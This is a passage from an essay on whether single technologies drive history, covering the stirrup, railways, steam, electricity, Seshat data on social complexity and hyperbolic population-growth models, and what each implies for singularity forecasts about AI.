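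Electricity shows how both views can be right. Within a few decades, London, Berlin and Chicago all had electric power. The dynamo helps to explain that, but it cannot explain why London had so many small stations, because all three cities had dynamos. Northcott describes a similar case, in which a government has 30 possible policies and the threat of an investment strike rules out the 5 radical ones. The threat explains why the government chose none of those 5, and the minister's preferences explain which of the other 25 it chose. A singularity forecast is a large-scale claim, so evidence that people had choices in particular cities does little to weaken it. It is a much greater problem for anyone who infers the details of a future society from its machines.

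The determinists' best reply to Little is that competition removes many of the choices. If a country rejects a technology or organises it badly, its rivals may become richer and better armed, and it will then have to copy them or risk defeat. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments promote new technology when they fear attack or coercion by other states. Little's example also supports the reply, because London's poor electricity supply held back its industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly. So technology can shape societies in the long run even though people make choices at every step. But the reply adds competition as a second driver, which belongs to X in Mackie's notation. Where competition is weak, a society can do without a useful machine for a long time.

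In *Technology Drives History, It Just Doesn't Drive it Very Far* (2011), the communications historian Marshall Poe offers a simpler defence of the idea that technology changes how people live. Over the last 100,000 years people have invented many tools and their way of life has changed, whereas chimpanzees have invented almost none and live as they did before. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tools, because people also differ from chimpanzees in language and much else. Poe thinks technology has changed less than people suppose, because human nature has stayed the same and people still form families, work and fight. He says technology could change more if it redesigned human beings or wiped them out. Vinge and Kurzweil would add a third possibility, the creation of machines that never had a human nature.

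The same dispute continues over AI. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders and many computer scientists for describing AI as an outside force that acts on society. It points out that academic specialists study how society shapes technology. The criticism of the language is fair, but it doesn't settle how large the effects of AI will be.

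### The stirrup and the plough

The best-known claim that one device created a social order comes from Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). White argued that the stirrup held a rider firmly enough to strike with a lance using the weight of his charging horse. Fighting this way required costly horses, armour and years of training, so in his account the Frankish rulers of the eighth century gave land to warriors who would fight for them on horseback, and who became the feudal aristocracy. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) quotes White's claim that "few inventions have been so simple as the stirrup" and that few had done so much to change history.

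The historians P. H. Sawyer and R. H. Hilton attacked the argument the following year. The encyclopedia article *Technological determinism* quotes their complaint about "scanty evidence about the progress of technology" and their view that English and Norman fighting methods differed little in the eleventh century. White had used the English as a contrast because they knew the stirrup but, in his view, had not understood its military value. The historian Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that the Frankish armies of the time relied mainly on foot soldiers and sieges, so there was no sudden change in warfare for the stirrup to explain.

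Even if White had his dates right, the stirrup alone was not enough to produce feudalism. Chinese and Byzantine cavalry used it too, and neither society came to resemble western Europe's. Besides the stirrup, the Franks had a weak central government, little coined money and large church estates that rulers could seize for their followers. White himself wrote that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to enter, which is a more cautious claim than the one he made about feudalism.

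His argument about the heavy plough is better, partly because it involves several changes at once. Farmers in northern Europe had wet, heavy soil that the light Mediterranean plough could not turn. The heavy plough had wheels, a blade to cut the turf and a curved board to turn it over, and it needed eight oxen. Few peasants owned eight, so they pooled their animals, combined their land into large open fields and made decisions in a village council. A new crop rotation also produced oats to feed horses. With a new harness and nailed shoes, a horse did 50 per cent more work per second than an ox and could work an hour or two longer each day.

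The economists Thomas Andersen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard tested part of this in *The Heavy Plow and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (2016). They reasoned that the plough should have made the most difference on fertile clay soil. After it spread, around the year 1000, towns did grow more in regions with such soil than in others. This is good evidence that a technology had large social effects, and that those effects depended on the soil.

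### America without railways

The economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if it had never had railways. Earlier historians had often treated them as indispensable. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel measured what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods by the best alternative:

social saving = (cost per ton-mile without railways − cost per ton-mile by rail) × ton-miles carried by rail

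If railways carry 10 billion ton-miles of grain at 1 cent each, and boats and wagons would have charged 1.5 cents, the social saving is half a cent times 10 billion, or 50 million dollars. This tends to overstate the loss from not having railways, since people would have shipped less at the higher price.

Fogel had to count more than freight charges, because water transport was often cheaper than rail but slower. He added the cost of cargo lost on the way and of the extra stocks merchants would have needed while canals were frozen. Farms far from water would have depended on expensive wagons, so he also considered about 5,000 miles of canals that Americans could have built instead of railways.

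Railways saved about 0.6 per cent of national product on long-distance shipments of farm products. Including shorter journeys from farms to local markets raised the saving to less than 3 per cent, and Fogel later put the figure for all freight below 5 per cent. In an economy growing by 4 per cent a year, that is little more than one year's growth. In Mackie's notation, Fogel had shown that Y included canals and wagons, which could have produced nearly the same income.

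Critics doubted whether canals could have carried so much traffic at the prices of 1890, when railways carried most of the goods. Crowded canals might have charged more. In 1969 the economic historian Paul David pressed a deeper objection, that the method holds the rest of the economy fixed. Cheap transport also lets factories sell to distant customers and grow larger, and people create new institutions around it. William Cronon described in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991) how Chicago merchants built grain elevators, introduced standard grades of grain and set up a futures market, where people could buy and sell grain for later delivery. A calculation based on freight costs misses part of the value of such changes.

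Later estimates vary. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) calculated how losing the railways would have reduced each county's access to markets. They estimated that farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value, but that the yearly loss would have been only about 3 per cent of national product, close to Fogel's result. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg found much larger gains from railways when they studied manufacturing and allowed for firms that had been too small to begin with. The gains also depend on the country. John Coatsworth estimated in 1979 that railways saved Mexico about a quarter or more of its national income in 1910, because it had few navigable rivers and poor roads. Fogel's result is therefore strong evidence that people can easily overrate a spectacular technology, but it doesn't show that railways were dispensable everywhere.

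### Steam and electric power

Steam and electricity are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most of an economy and keep improving them for decades. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, put the computer in the same group and say that such technologies have arguably changed warfare more profoundly than individual weapons have. Steam and electricity are therefore better comparisons for computing than the stirrup is.

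In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate steam's contribution to British growth. He combined the increase in steam-powered capital per worker, weighted by its share of national income, with the rise in total factor productivity in activities that used steam, weighted by their share of the economy. He counted railways and steamships as well as engines in factories and mines.

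Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts found that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800, and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution rose to about 0.2 points a year from 1830 to 1850 and peaked at about 0.4 points from 1850 to 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent. From 1870 to 1910 it was still about 0.3 points. These rates imply that steam had raised output per worker by about 1 per cent by 1830, and by a little over a quarter more by 1910.

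Steam was slow to affect growth because early engines burned so much coal that many mill owners found water power cheaper. High-pressure engines, which used much less coal, became common only around the middle of the nineteenth century, and railways needed tracks, stations and capital. Steam therefore contributed little to growth in the early years of the Industrial Revolution, even though people often treat the steam engine as the revolution's cause.

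Growth accounting can estimate how much of Britain's growth was associated with steam, but not how Britain would have grown without it. Hebb's field illustrates this weakness. Without steam, inventors might have improved water wheels further, which would mean that steam contributed less than the estimate. Or a shortage of good river sites might have stopped industry from growing, which would mean that steam contributed more.

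Paul David told a similar story about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about another twenty years to reach half.

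The main reason was factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to the power they needed. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

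The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required cheap power from the electricity companies, architects and engineers who could design the new factories, and owners willing to give up old ones that still made money. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David linked roughly half of the increase to the spread of electric motors. The motors may not have produced that half alone, because the firms that installed them were often putting up new buildings and reorganising work at the same time.

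Business organisation had to change too. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that large American corporations, with professional managers and separate divisions, were essential to the industrial growth of about 1880 to 1930. Hughes concludes that such corporations raised productivity in this period as much as electric power did. Standard Oil concentrated about a quarter of the world's kerosene production in three efficient refineries, which made kerosene much cheaper. It needed managers to coordinate the wells, pipelines and sales as well as the refining equipment.

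This is the kind of delay that Max More expected, but a part that holds back a system can also attract inventors. Hughes called such a part a reverse salient, a military term for a section of the front line that lags behind the rest. When shipbuilders changed from wood to iron and installed electric motors, the magnetic compass became unreliable. Guns also gained range, so small errors in direction mattered more. The naval arms race funded research, and Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not disturb. People solved the compass problem because the rest of the ship had become more valuable.

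### When the technology does the thinking

Engines and motors replaced muscle, but people had to invent every use for them. Machine intelligence could do some of that work, so the forty years between Edison's power stations and the productivity gains of the 1920s are a doubtful guide to how soon AI will have a similar effect. An intelligent machine might have proposed the single-storey factory in 1883, taught the design to every architect who asked, and worked out for each owner whether rebuilding would pay.

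Much of the delay, however, had causes other than a shortage of ideas. Power companies had to build generating stations and lay cables, and an owner with a sound old factory had good reason to wait until it wore out. A new competitor with no old factory would still have had to build one. We cannot tell from the history of electricity how much time better thinking would have saved, because nobody recorded how long each cause of delay would have lasted without the others.

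Fogel's method also needs an alternative with a known price. For railways, he could use the prices of canals and wagons, and for AI that does ordinary office work, one could use the wages of the people who do it now. But if a machine does as much research in a year as a billion scientists, there are not enough scientists to hire instead. Multiplying the quantity of research by a scientist's salary would give a social saving larger than the whole economy, which is too high because nobody would buy so much research at that price.

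The feedback in these older technologies was also weaker than the kind Good and Solomonoff described. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal easier to obtain and steam engines cheaper to run. Steam-driven tools later helped make better engines. This loop lasted for more than a century without producing runaway growth, but people designed the engines, and the engines did not make them think faster.

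## What do databases of past societies show about the causes of growing complexity?

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, worked with a large team of historians and archaeologists to build Seshat, a databank covering the last 10,000 years, so that he could compare hundreds of real societies. Comparing real societies avoids having to imagine, for example, what one country would have been like without railways. The team uses Seshat to test theories of social complexity, meaning the scale and elaboration of a society as measured by its population, territory, hierarchy, government, infrastructure and similar traits. If one technology has usually driven the growth of complexity, Seshat is a good place to look for evidence of it.

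### Turning history into numbers

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, divided the world into ten regions and picked three places in each: one where centralised societies arose early, one where they arose late, and one in between. For each century from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900, they identified the society that controlled each place. Research assistants then coded 51 variables for that society from the published literature, and specialists checked their work. Some are quantities, such as the population of the largest town, but most are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the society had full-time judges, a postal service or coins.

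The coders can also record doubt by marking a trait "inferred present" or "inferred absent". *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) reworked the data and scored "present" as 1, "inferred present" as 0.9, "inferred absent" as 0.1 and "absent" as 0.

About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the 2018 data are missing. Leaving out every incomplete row would have removed nearly half of the rows and left only one for Australia and Oceania. The team instead used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with a plausible value estimated from the rest of the data. They did this many times and repeated the analysis on each completed copy.

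The way researchers fill gaps in the data can reverse a result. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) recount one case in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of Turchin's field. In 2019 several of Seshat's architects reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before moralizing gods, which punish people for wronging each other. Beheim and colleagues then showed that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the team had treated them as evidence that such gods were absent. When the critics used only the observed data, or standard imputation, the order reversed, and the paper was retracted in 2021. A society without writing can fear a punishing god and leave no record of it, so gaps in the early centuries are poor evidence that people lacked such beliefs.

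### One index for many societies

The team combined the 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text, and money. They then used principal component analysis to find out how far these characteristics rise and fall together.

Turchin and colleagues found that the first principal component of the nine characteristics accounted for 77 per cent of the variation among societies. With only two characteristics, such as population and levels of hierarchy, we could plot each society as a point on a graph. If the two were unrelated, the points would form a round cloud. If larger societies have more levels, the cloud stretches into a cigar shape. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cigar, and a society's position on that line can replace its two scores without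 much loss of information. The same method works with nine characteristics. If all nine were unrelated, the first component would account for about a ninth of the variation, or 11 per cent.

To check whether the pattern also held in each region, they left out one region at a time, worked out from the others how the characteristics go together, and used this to predict the missing region. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical score was 0.91 for North America and about 0.7 for Africa and East Asia, but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had eight cases.

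So a single number describes a good deal of social complexity, but this does not mean that complexity has a single cause. If every pair of the nine characteristics had the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation would be

(1 + 8*r*) / 9

and a share of 77 per cent would need an *r* of about 0.74. Only correlations enter this formula. Government and infrastructure will be correlated if officials build roads, if roads make it possible to have officials, or if conquest brings both. The first component comes out the same in all these cases. A school nurse who measured children's height, weight and shoe size would likewise find one component, and she would still not know whether food, genes or age explained it.

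The 77 per cent figure is also uncertain. Miranda and Freeman got 68 per cent after correcting typing errors in the data and filling the gaps by another method. They also found that societies of very different types could have the same complexity score.

### Growth in stages

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, accepted the 2018 calculation but thought it hid how societies develop. They also noted that its "414 societies" were 414 data points from 285 societies. They gave an artificial example in which *x* = *t* and *y* = sin(2*t*), with *t* running from −7 to 7. The points span 14 units in *x* but only 2 in *y*, so the first component lies almost exactly along *x* and holds nearly all the variation. An analyst who stopped there would dismiss *y* as noise, even though *x* determines *y* exactly.

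Shin and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Seshat's second component, which accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation. A society scores high on it when its writing, texts and money are advanced for its size. As overall complexity rises, the average score falls, then rises, then falls again. They concluded that societies first grow mainly in size, up to what they call the Scale Threshold. Writing, money and record-keeping then develop faster than size does. Beyond a second point, the Information Threshold, societies again grow mainly in size. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC. The Kansai region of Japan crossed the second between AD 400 and 500, and by 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal system modelled on China's.

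Most of the American societies in the sample never reached the first threshold. Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, came close around 1200. Shin and colleagues suspect that a lack of pack animals kept these societies too small to need writing. But the sample left out the Maya, who had a full writing system, as well as Teotihuacan and the Aztecs. The exact positions of the thresholds are also uncertain, because Shin and colleagues found them by inspecting averages on a graph, and societies differ most between the two thresholds.

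The idea that different things limit growth at different stages is still a useful warning. Someone who studied only one stage might conclude that whatever limited growth then is what drives complexity, such as population in the first stage or writing in the middle one.

### Seventeen candidate causes

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used data on 373 societies in 35 places to explain social complexity, not just measure it. They tried to predict a society's scale (its population, territory and largest town combined), how many levels of hierarchy it had, and how specialised its government was.

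The model predicts a society's complexity in each century from its complexity and other traits in the century before. This time lag helps to show the direction of causation, because an empire of 700 BC cannot have caused the cavalry of 800 BC. However, a third factor could still have encouraged cavalry first and empires later.

The team collected 17 predictors from rival theories and tried every combination of including or excluding each one, up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 models. They ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit to the data and worsens with each extra term.

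| Kind of theory | Predictors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Crop yield; years since farming became common | Supported |
| War between societies | Range of weapons, armour and fortifications; iron and cavalry | Supported |
| Useful functions of the state | Public works; irrigation; largest town; markets; money; writing and records | Not supported |
| Size | Population; territory | Not supported |
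| Conflict within society | Social classes; levels of hierarchy; grain as the staple crop | Not supported |
| Religion | Moralizing gods; human sacrifice | Not supported |

Some of the unsupported predictors appeared in a best model, but their effects were weak and sometimes negative. Models that combined agriculture with the functions of the state scored 23 to 63 points worse than the best model, and by convention a gap of more than 10 points means a model has essentially no support. In UCLA Anderson Review's *Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations*, Romain Wacziarg, an economist on the team, says the strength of cavalry and iron weapons as predictors surprised the team more than the strength of farming did.

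The best models explained about 90 per cent of the variation, but much of that is easy to explain because a society usually resembles itself a century earlier. Without the terms for a society's own past, the models explained 58 to 71 per cent.

The failure of writing and records to predict growing complexity seems to contradict Shin and colleagues, who thought that information limits growth. Both could be right, because the 2022 team estimated the average effect of information across all societies, which could hide a limit that matters only in the middle of the range. But the team also tested for curved effects, so this may not fully explain the disagreement.

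### How large the effects are

For scale, Turchin and colleagues give this equation:

next scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale is logarithmic, so 3 corresponds to about a thousand people and 6 to about a million. Yield is in tonnes per hectare. The last term is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 for a society with one of them, and 2 for a society with both. One more tonne per hectare makes a society about 1.26 times as large after a century as it would otherwise have been. A thousand more years of farming makes it 1.05 times as large, and gaining both iron and cavalry makes it 2.1 times as large.

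The effects of iron and cavalry accumulate over later centuries and then level off. With farming history held at 3,000 years and yield at one tonne per hectare, the equation predicts that a society without iron or cavalry will settle at a scale of 4.56, or about 36,000 people. With both, it will settle at 6, or a million people. The society grows about sixfold after three centuries and ninefold after four, and then more and more slowly.

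Turchin and colleagues see a similar delay in the historical record. Very large empires arose in each major part of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry arrived. The largest empires then stayed near 3 million square kilometres for almost two thousand years, until gunpowder weapons spread. In this account, a new military technology raises the maximum size of empires once, and further growth requires another invention.

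Because scale is measured logarithmically, the effects of farming and cavalry on the number of people multiply, just as the length and width of Hebb's field multiply to give its area. Cavalry therefore adds more people to a society that farming has already made large.

Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. In 23 per cent of the 88 regions the team studied where farming was common by 500 BC, no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres arose before 1500. Where one did arise, the most common delay after farming was about two thousand years. The team also calls farming necessary, but it cannot show this by counting only farming regions. It acknowledges that some hunting and fishing societies became fairly complex, and it wants to add more of them to Seshat.

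Hawaii is a useful test of a single technology because Western weapons came to it from outside. Before James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778, four or more chiefdoms ruled the islands, and the largest island had been united and divided several times. Soon after the weapons arrived, Kamehameha I used them to unite the whole archipelago. They explain the timing of unification well, but he already had a chiefdom with farmers and warriors. That chiefdom is part of what Mackie called X, the conditions that must accompany a cause.

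### Where military technology came from

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) examines what drove the development of military technology, which may itself have driven the growth of states. The study recorded whether societies used each of 46 technologies, including kinds of weapon, armour, fortification and transport animal, and applied the same century-by-century method to the total number each society used.

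The strongest predictor of a past society's military technology was the technology it already had. Next came iron and cavalry, which prompted neighbours to develop better armour, crossbows and fortifications. World population was third, in line with the economist Michael Kremer's argument that more people means more potential inventors. Societies also had better weapons if they spoke languages related to those of well-armed societies, or lay close to the Silk Routes that connected East and West Eurasia. Crop yields had a smaller and less certain effect. No single theory predicted military technology as well as a combination of them did.

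A society's size and sophistication made no detectable difference to its military technology. Arabia still had fairly small societies when it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around AD 300, through trade links with the Persian and Roman empires. Mounted warfare began among steppe peoples who had no state. The 2022 team therefore treats military technology as an outside cause, not as a product of large states.

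Treating world population and trade routes as outside influences is reasonable for one society but doubtful for the world as a whole, because both depend on what societies do. If large states raised the population or protected merchants, they would have sped up invention everywhere. A comparison between societies could not detect this, because world population in any century is the same for all of them. For the same reason, the result for world population is weaker evidence than it seems. Anything else that grew steadily worldwide might have fitted the data as well, and Turchin and colleagues concede that a related variable could predict better.

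### Warfare or transport?

Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) builds a general theory on this work. It argues that competition between societies pushed them to grow and to develop institutions for larger-scale cooperation, according to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where he works. In 2026 several scholars responded from archaeology, economics and the theory of state origins. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos summarise the criticism as being that patterns across a sample of societies may not support Turchin's causal conclusions, because finding an association repeatedly does not demonstrate the mechanism behind it.

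The 2022 team uses iron and cavalry as a sign of intense warfare, but horses also carried messages, officials and goods, and iron made better ploughs and axes. Horses might have helped empires grow by letting rulers govern more distant provinces, even if war had become no fiercer. The team's own examples also fit this explanation. The team suggests that the Aztecs controlled little territory because they had to move troops and supplies on foot, and that it was no coincidence that the Incas, who built the only very large empire in the Americas, had llamas to carry loads. Iron and cavalry also spread so closely together that the team could not separate their effects. The statistics support the claim that something connected with horses and iron enlarged states, but showing that it was war requires other evidence.

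Turchin replies to his critics that populations can behave regularly even when individuals are unpredictable, just as the laws of thermodynamics arise from the chaotic motion of molecules. This is a fair answer to historians who say that chance rules out any regularity in history, but it does not show which mechanism produces a given regularity. The abstract of the 2022 paper refers to a "strong causal role", but the main text is more careful. It calls its causal interpretations provisional, acknowledges that an omitted variable could be the true cause, and calls for detailed studies of particular societies.

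After the retraction of their earlier claim about religion, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* that complex societies and moralizing religions tend to occur together because warfare and available resources encouraged both, not because either produced the other.

Nearly all this evidence comes from one databank, Seshat. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that 30 per cent of the 127 works in their review used or discussed Seshat, and that Turchin was an author of 35 per cent. Shin's group and Miranda and Freeman are outside critics, but they analysed the same data, so any errors in the original coding would affect their results too. Miranda and Freeman compared their results with those of the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who had used a separate atlas of past cultures, and both found two broad types of society. This agreement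 gives some support to the general pattern, though not to the role of cavalry, but it is only partly independent because Peregrine is a member of the Seshat team.

### What carries over to a modern technology

These results partly support both sides of the argument about single drivers. Thirteen of the 17 predictors added little, which counts against the view that a forecast must include everything historians have thought important. A technology from outside could also enlarge societies many times over. But the best models always included agriculture as well as military technology, and farming usually began thousands of years before the large states appeared.

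Seshat's data cannot show whether change could become as fast as a singularity forecast requires. The database has one entry per century, so a transformation that took thirty years would look the same as one that took ninety. Some of its measures, including those for military technology (at most 46 points) and government, also have a maximum score, so they would level off even if the real change continued. Population and territory have no maximum, so the long plateau in the size of empires is better evidence that the effects of iron and cavalry ran out.

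The closest thing in these data to the feedback Good described is a slower loop, in which more people produce more inventions, and better tools then feed more people. The 2021 study tested only the first half, the effect of population on technology.

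## Do long records of population and output point to a singularity?

If more people produce more inventions, and those inventions feed more people, population should grow faster the larger it gets. Historians have estimated world population back to the Stone Age. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted curves to these estimates, or to estimates of world output, and extended the curves into the future, where some reach infinity within a lifetime.

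### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, a quantity *N* grows at a constant rate *r* whatever its size, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises in proportion to *N*:

exponential: *dN/dt* = *rN*, so *N* = *N*₀e^(*rt*)

hyperbolic: *dN/dt* = *cN*², so *N* = *N*₀ / (1 − *cN*₀*t*)

Here *N*₀ is the size at the start and *dN/dt* is the increase per year. The exponential never reaches infinity, but the hyperbolic formula divides by zero when *t* = 1/(*cN*₀). The table shows two towns that each start with 1,000 people and take a century to double for the first time.

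| Year | Exponential town | Yearly growth | Hyperbolic town | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.7% | 2,000 | 1% |
| 150 | 2,800 | 0.7% | 4,000 | 2% |
| 190 | 3,700 | 0.7% | 20,000 | 10% |
| 199 | 4,000 | 0.7% | 200,000 | 100% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.7% | infinite | infinite |

After fifty years the towns differ by only 6 per cent, so it would take a good census to tell them apart.

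Both are special cases of a rule in which the growth rate equals *s* × *N*^*B*. With *B* = 0 growth is exponential, and with *B* = 1 it is the hyperbolic growth in the table. With any *B* above zero, *N* reaches infinity in 1/(*B* × current growth rate) years. But growth can speed up without reaching infinity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of *N*, *N* eventually outpaces any exponential but stays finite at every date.

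### Infinity on a Friday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of animal populations, because animals compete for food. People can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. The best fit was

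*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The years run out at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really expect an infinite number of people and used the equation to get attention for the problem of population growth.

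In the table below, the estimates up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are rounded.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
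| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The formula held up for more than three decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994. Soon afterwards, the prediction exceeded the actual population.

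The failure was visible in the growth rate some twenty years earlier. The formula implies growth of 1.7 per cent a year in 1970 and 2.1 per cent in 1980, but population grew by about 1.9 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. Growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, which the formula does not represent. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that food production would keep up. But they thought stopping the growth would take deliberate control, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on large families. Some governments restricted births, but birth rates also fell in countries that did not.

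They had defended their date by pointing out that it was stable. With the same formula and the data of their own times, Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Charlemagne to within 300. But all of that data came from before the worldwide fall in birth rates, so it could not show whether the pattern would continue once birth rates fell.

### More people, more ideas

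The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve. His simplest model has three parts, where *P* is population, *A* is the level of technology, and the amount of land is fixed at 1.

- Output is *A* × *P*^*a*, with *a* below 1, so each extra person on the same land adds less than the one before.
- Population grows until income per person falls to a fixed level *y*, which makes *P* = (*A*/*y*)^(1/(1 − *a*)). If *a* is two thirds, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people.
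- Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at the rate *g* × *P*.

Together these give

growth rate of population = *g* × *P* / (1 − *a*)

which is hyperbolic growth with *B* = 1. Neither half of the loop would explode alone. A fixed population would invent at a steady rate, and a population with fixed technology would stop growing.

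To test the model, Kremer compared world population's growth rate with its size in 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Extending that line from the 1990 population again gives an infinite population in about 2026, though Kremer did not make that forecast.

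He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If more people means more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500. The regions did rank in the same order by technology as by land area, with the Old World first, then the Americas, then Australia, and last Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The two orders would match by chance one time in 24. This is the best evidence that population affects invention, but there are only four cases, and the regions differed in other ways, such as their supply of animals for riding and ploughing. When the model's main constant is set to match the Old World, its prediction for the population density of the Americas is also only about a sixth of the estimated figure.

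Kremer's full model has no population explosion, because population takes time to respond to better technology. As invention speeds up, births can't keep pace, so income per person rises. Above a certain income people have fewer children, and population growth slows. This last step is a separate premise, which he took from studies of fertility and could not have inferred from the long population record.

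Technological growth then depends on whether new ideas get harder to find. If they do, the growth rate of technology eventually settles at a multiple of the population growth rate. In one version of the model that Kremer matched to modern data, population growth of 1 per cent a year keeps technology growing at 2 per cent. If population stops growing, technological growth falls toward zero.

### Saving towards a singularity

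Hanson's 1998 model of investment produces a date without any link between population and ideas. With his standard assumption about how people weigh risk, it reduces to

*R* = (*d* − *n*) / (*i* − *s*)

*R* is the yearly return on capital to society as a whole, *d* is the rate at which people discount the future, *n* is the growth rate of population, and *s* is the share of capital that goes into making more capital. An investor keeps only a fraction *i* of the return, because others copy a good product or benefit from it in other ways. Consumption per person grows at the rate *sR* − *n*.

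For 1995, Hanson used *d* = 3 per cent and *n* = 1.4 per cent, set *i* at 0.5, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary, and calculated *s* as 0.34. These values give a return of 10 per cent and growth of 2 per cent a year. If *s* rose to 0.48, the return would be 80 per cent and growth 37 per cent. The formula divides by zero when *s* equals *i*.

Hanson estimates that *s* was 13 per cent of *i* in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. If that trend continued, *s* would be close to 100 per cent of *i* near 2150. This date is weakly supported because he inferred the percentages from growth rates using the model itself, and the figure for 1750 relies on two countries. The explosion also would not happen if technology did not supply enough worthwhile projects for all that saving.

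The model is more useful for judging whether computing could bring the date forward. Investors fund the best projects first, so the return that matters is the one on the worst project anyone still thinks worth funding. A technology that makes some projects very profitable has little effect on that return. Rivals race to be first, and their spending uses up the extra profit. To cause explosive growth, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital, and in 1998 Hanson thought none had come close to that.

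### A sequence of growth modes

In the same year Hanson proposed a different reading of history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted two million years of world output with a sum of exponentials:

*Y* = *c*₁e^(*r*₁*t*) + *c*₂e^(*r*₂*t*) + *c*₃e^(*r*₃*t*) + …

Robin Hanson's "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" fits the history of world output with a combination of exponential growth terms. The faster terms start out too small to notice, and each in turn comes to dominate. Hanson called the main stages hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each stage, and about a hundred times faster than in the stage before.

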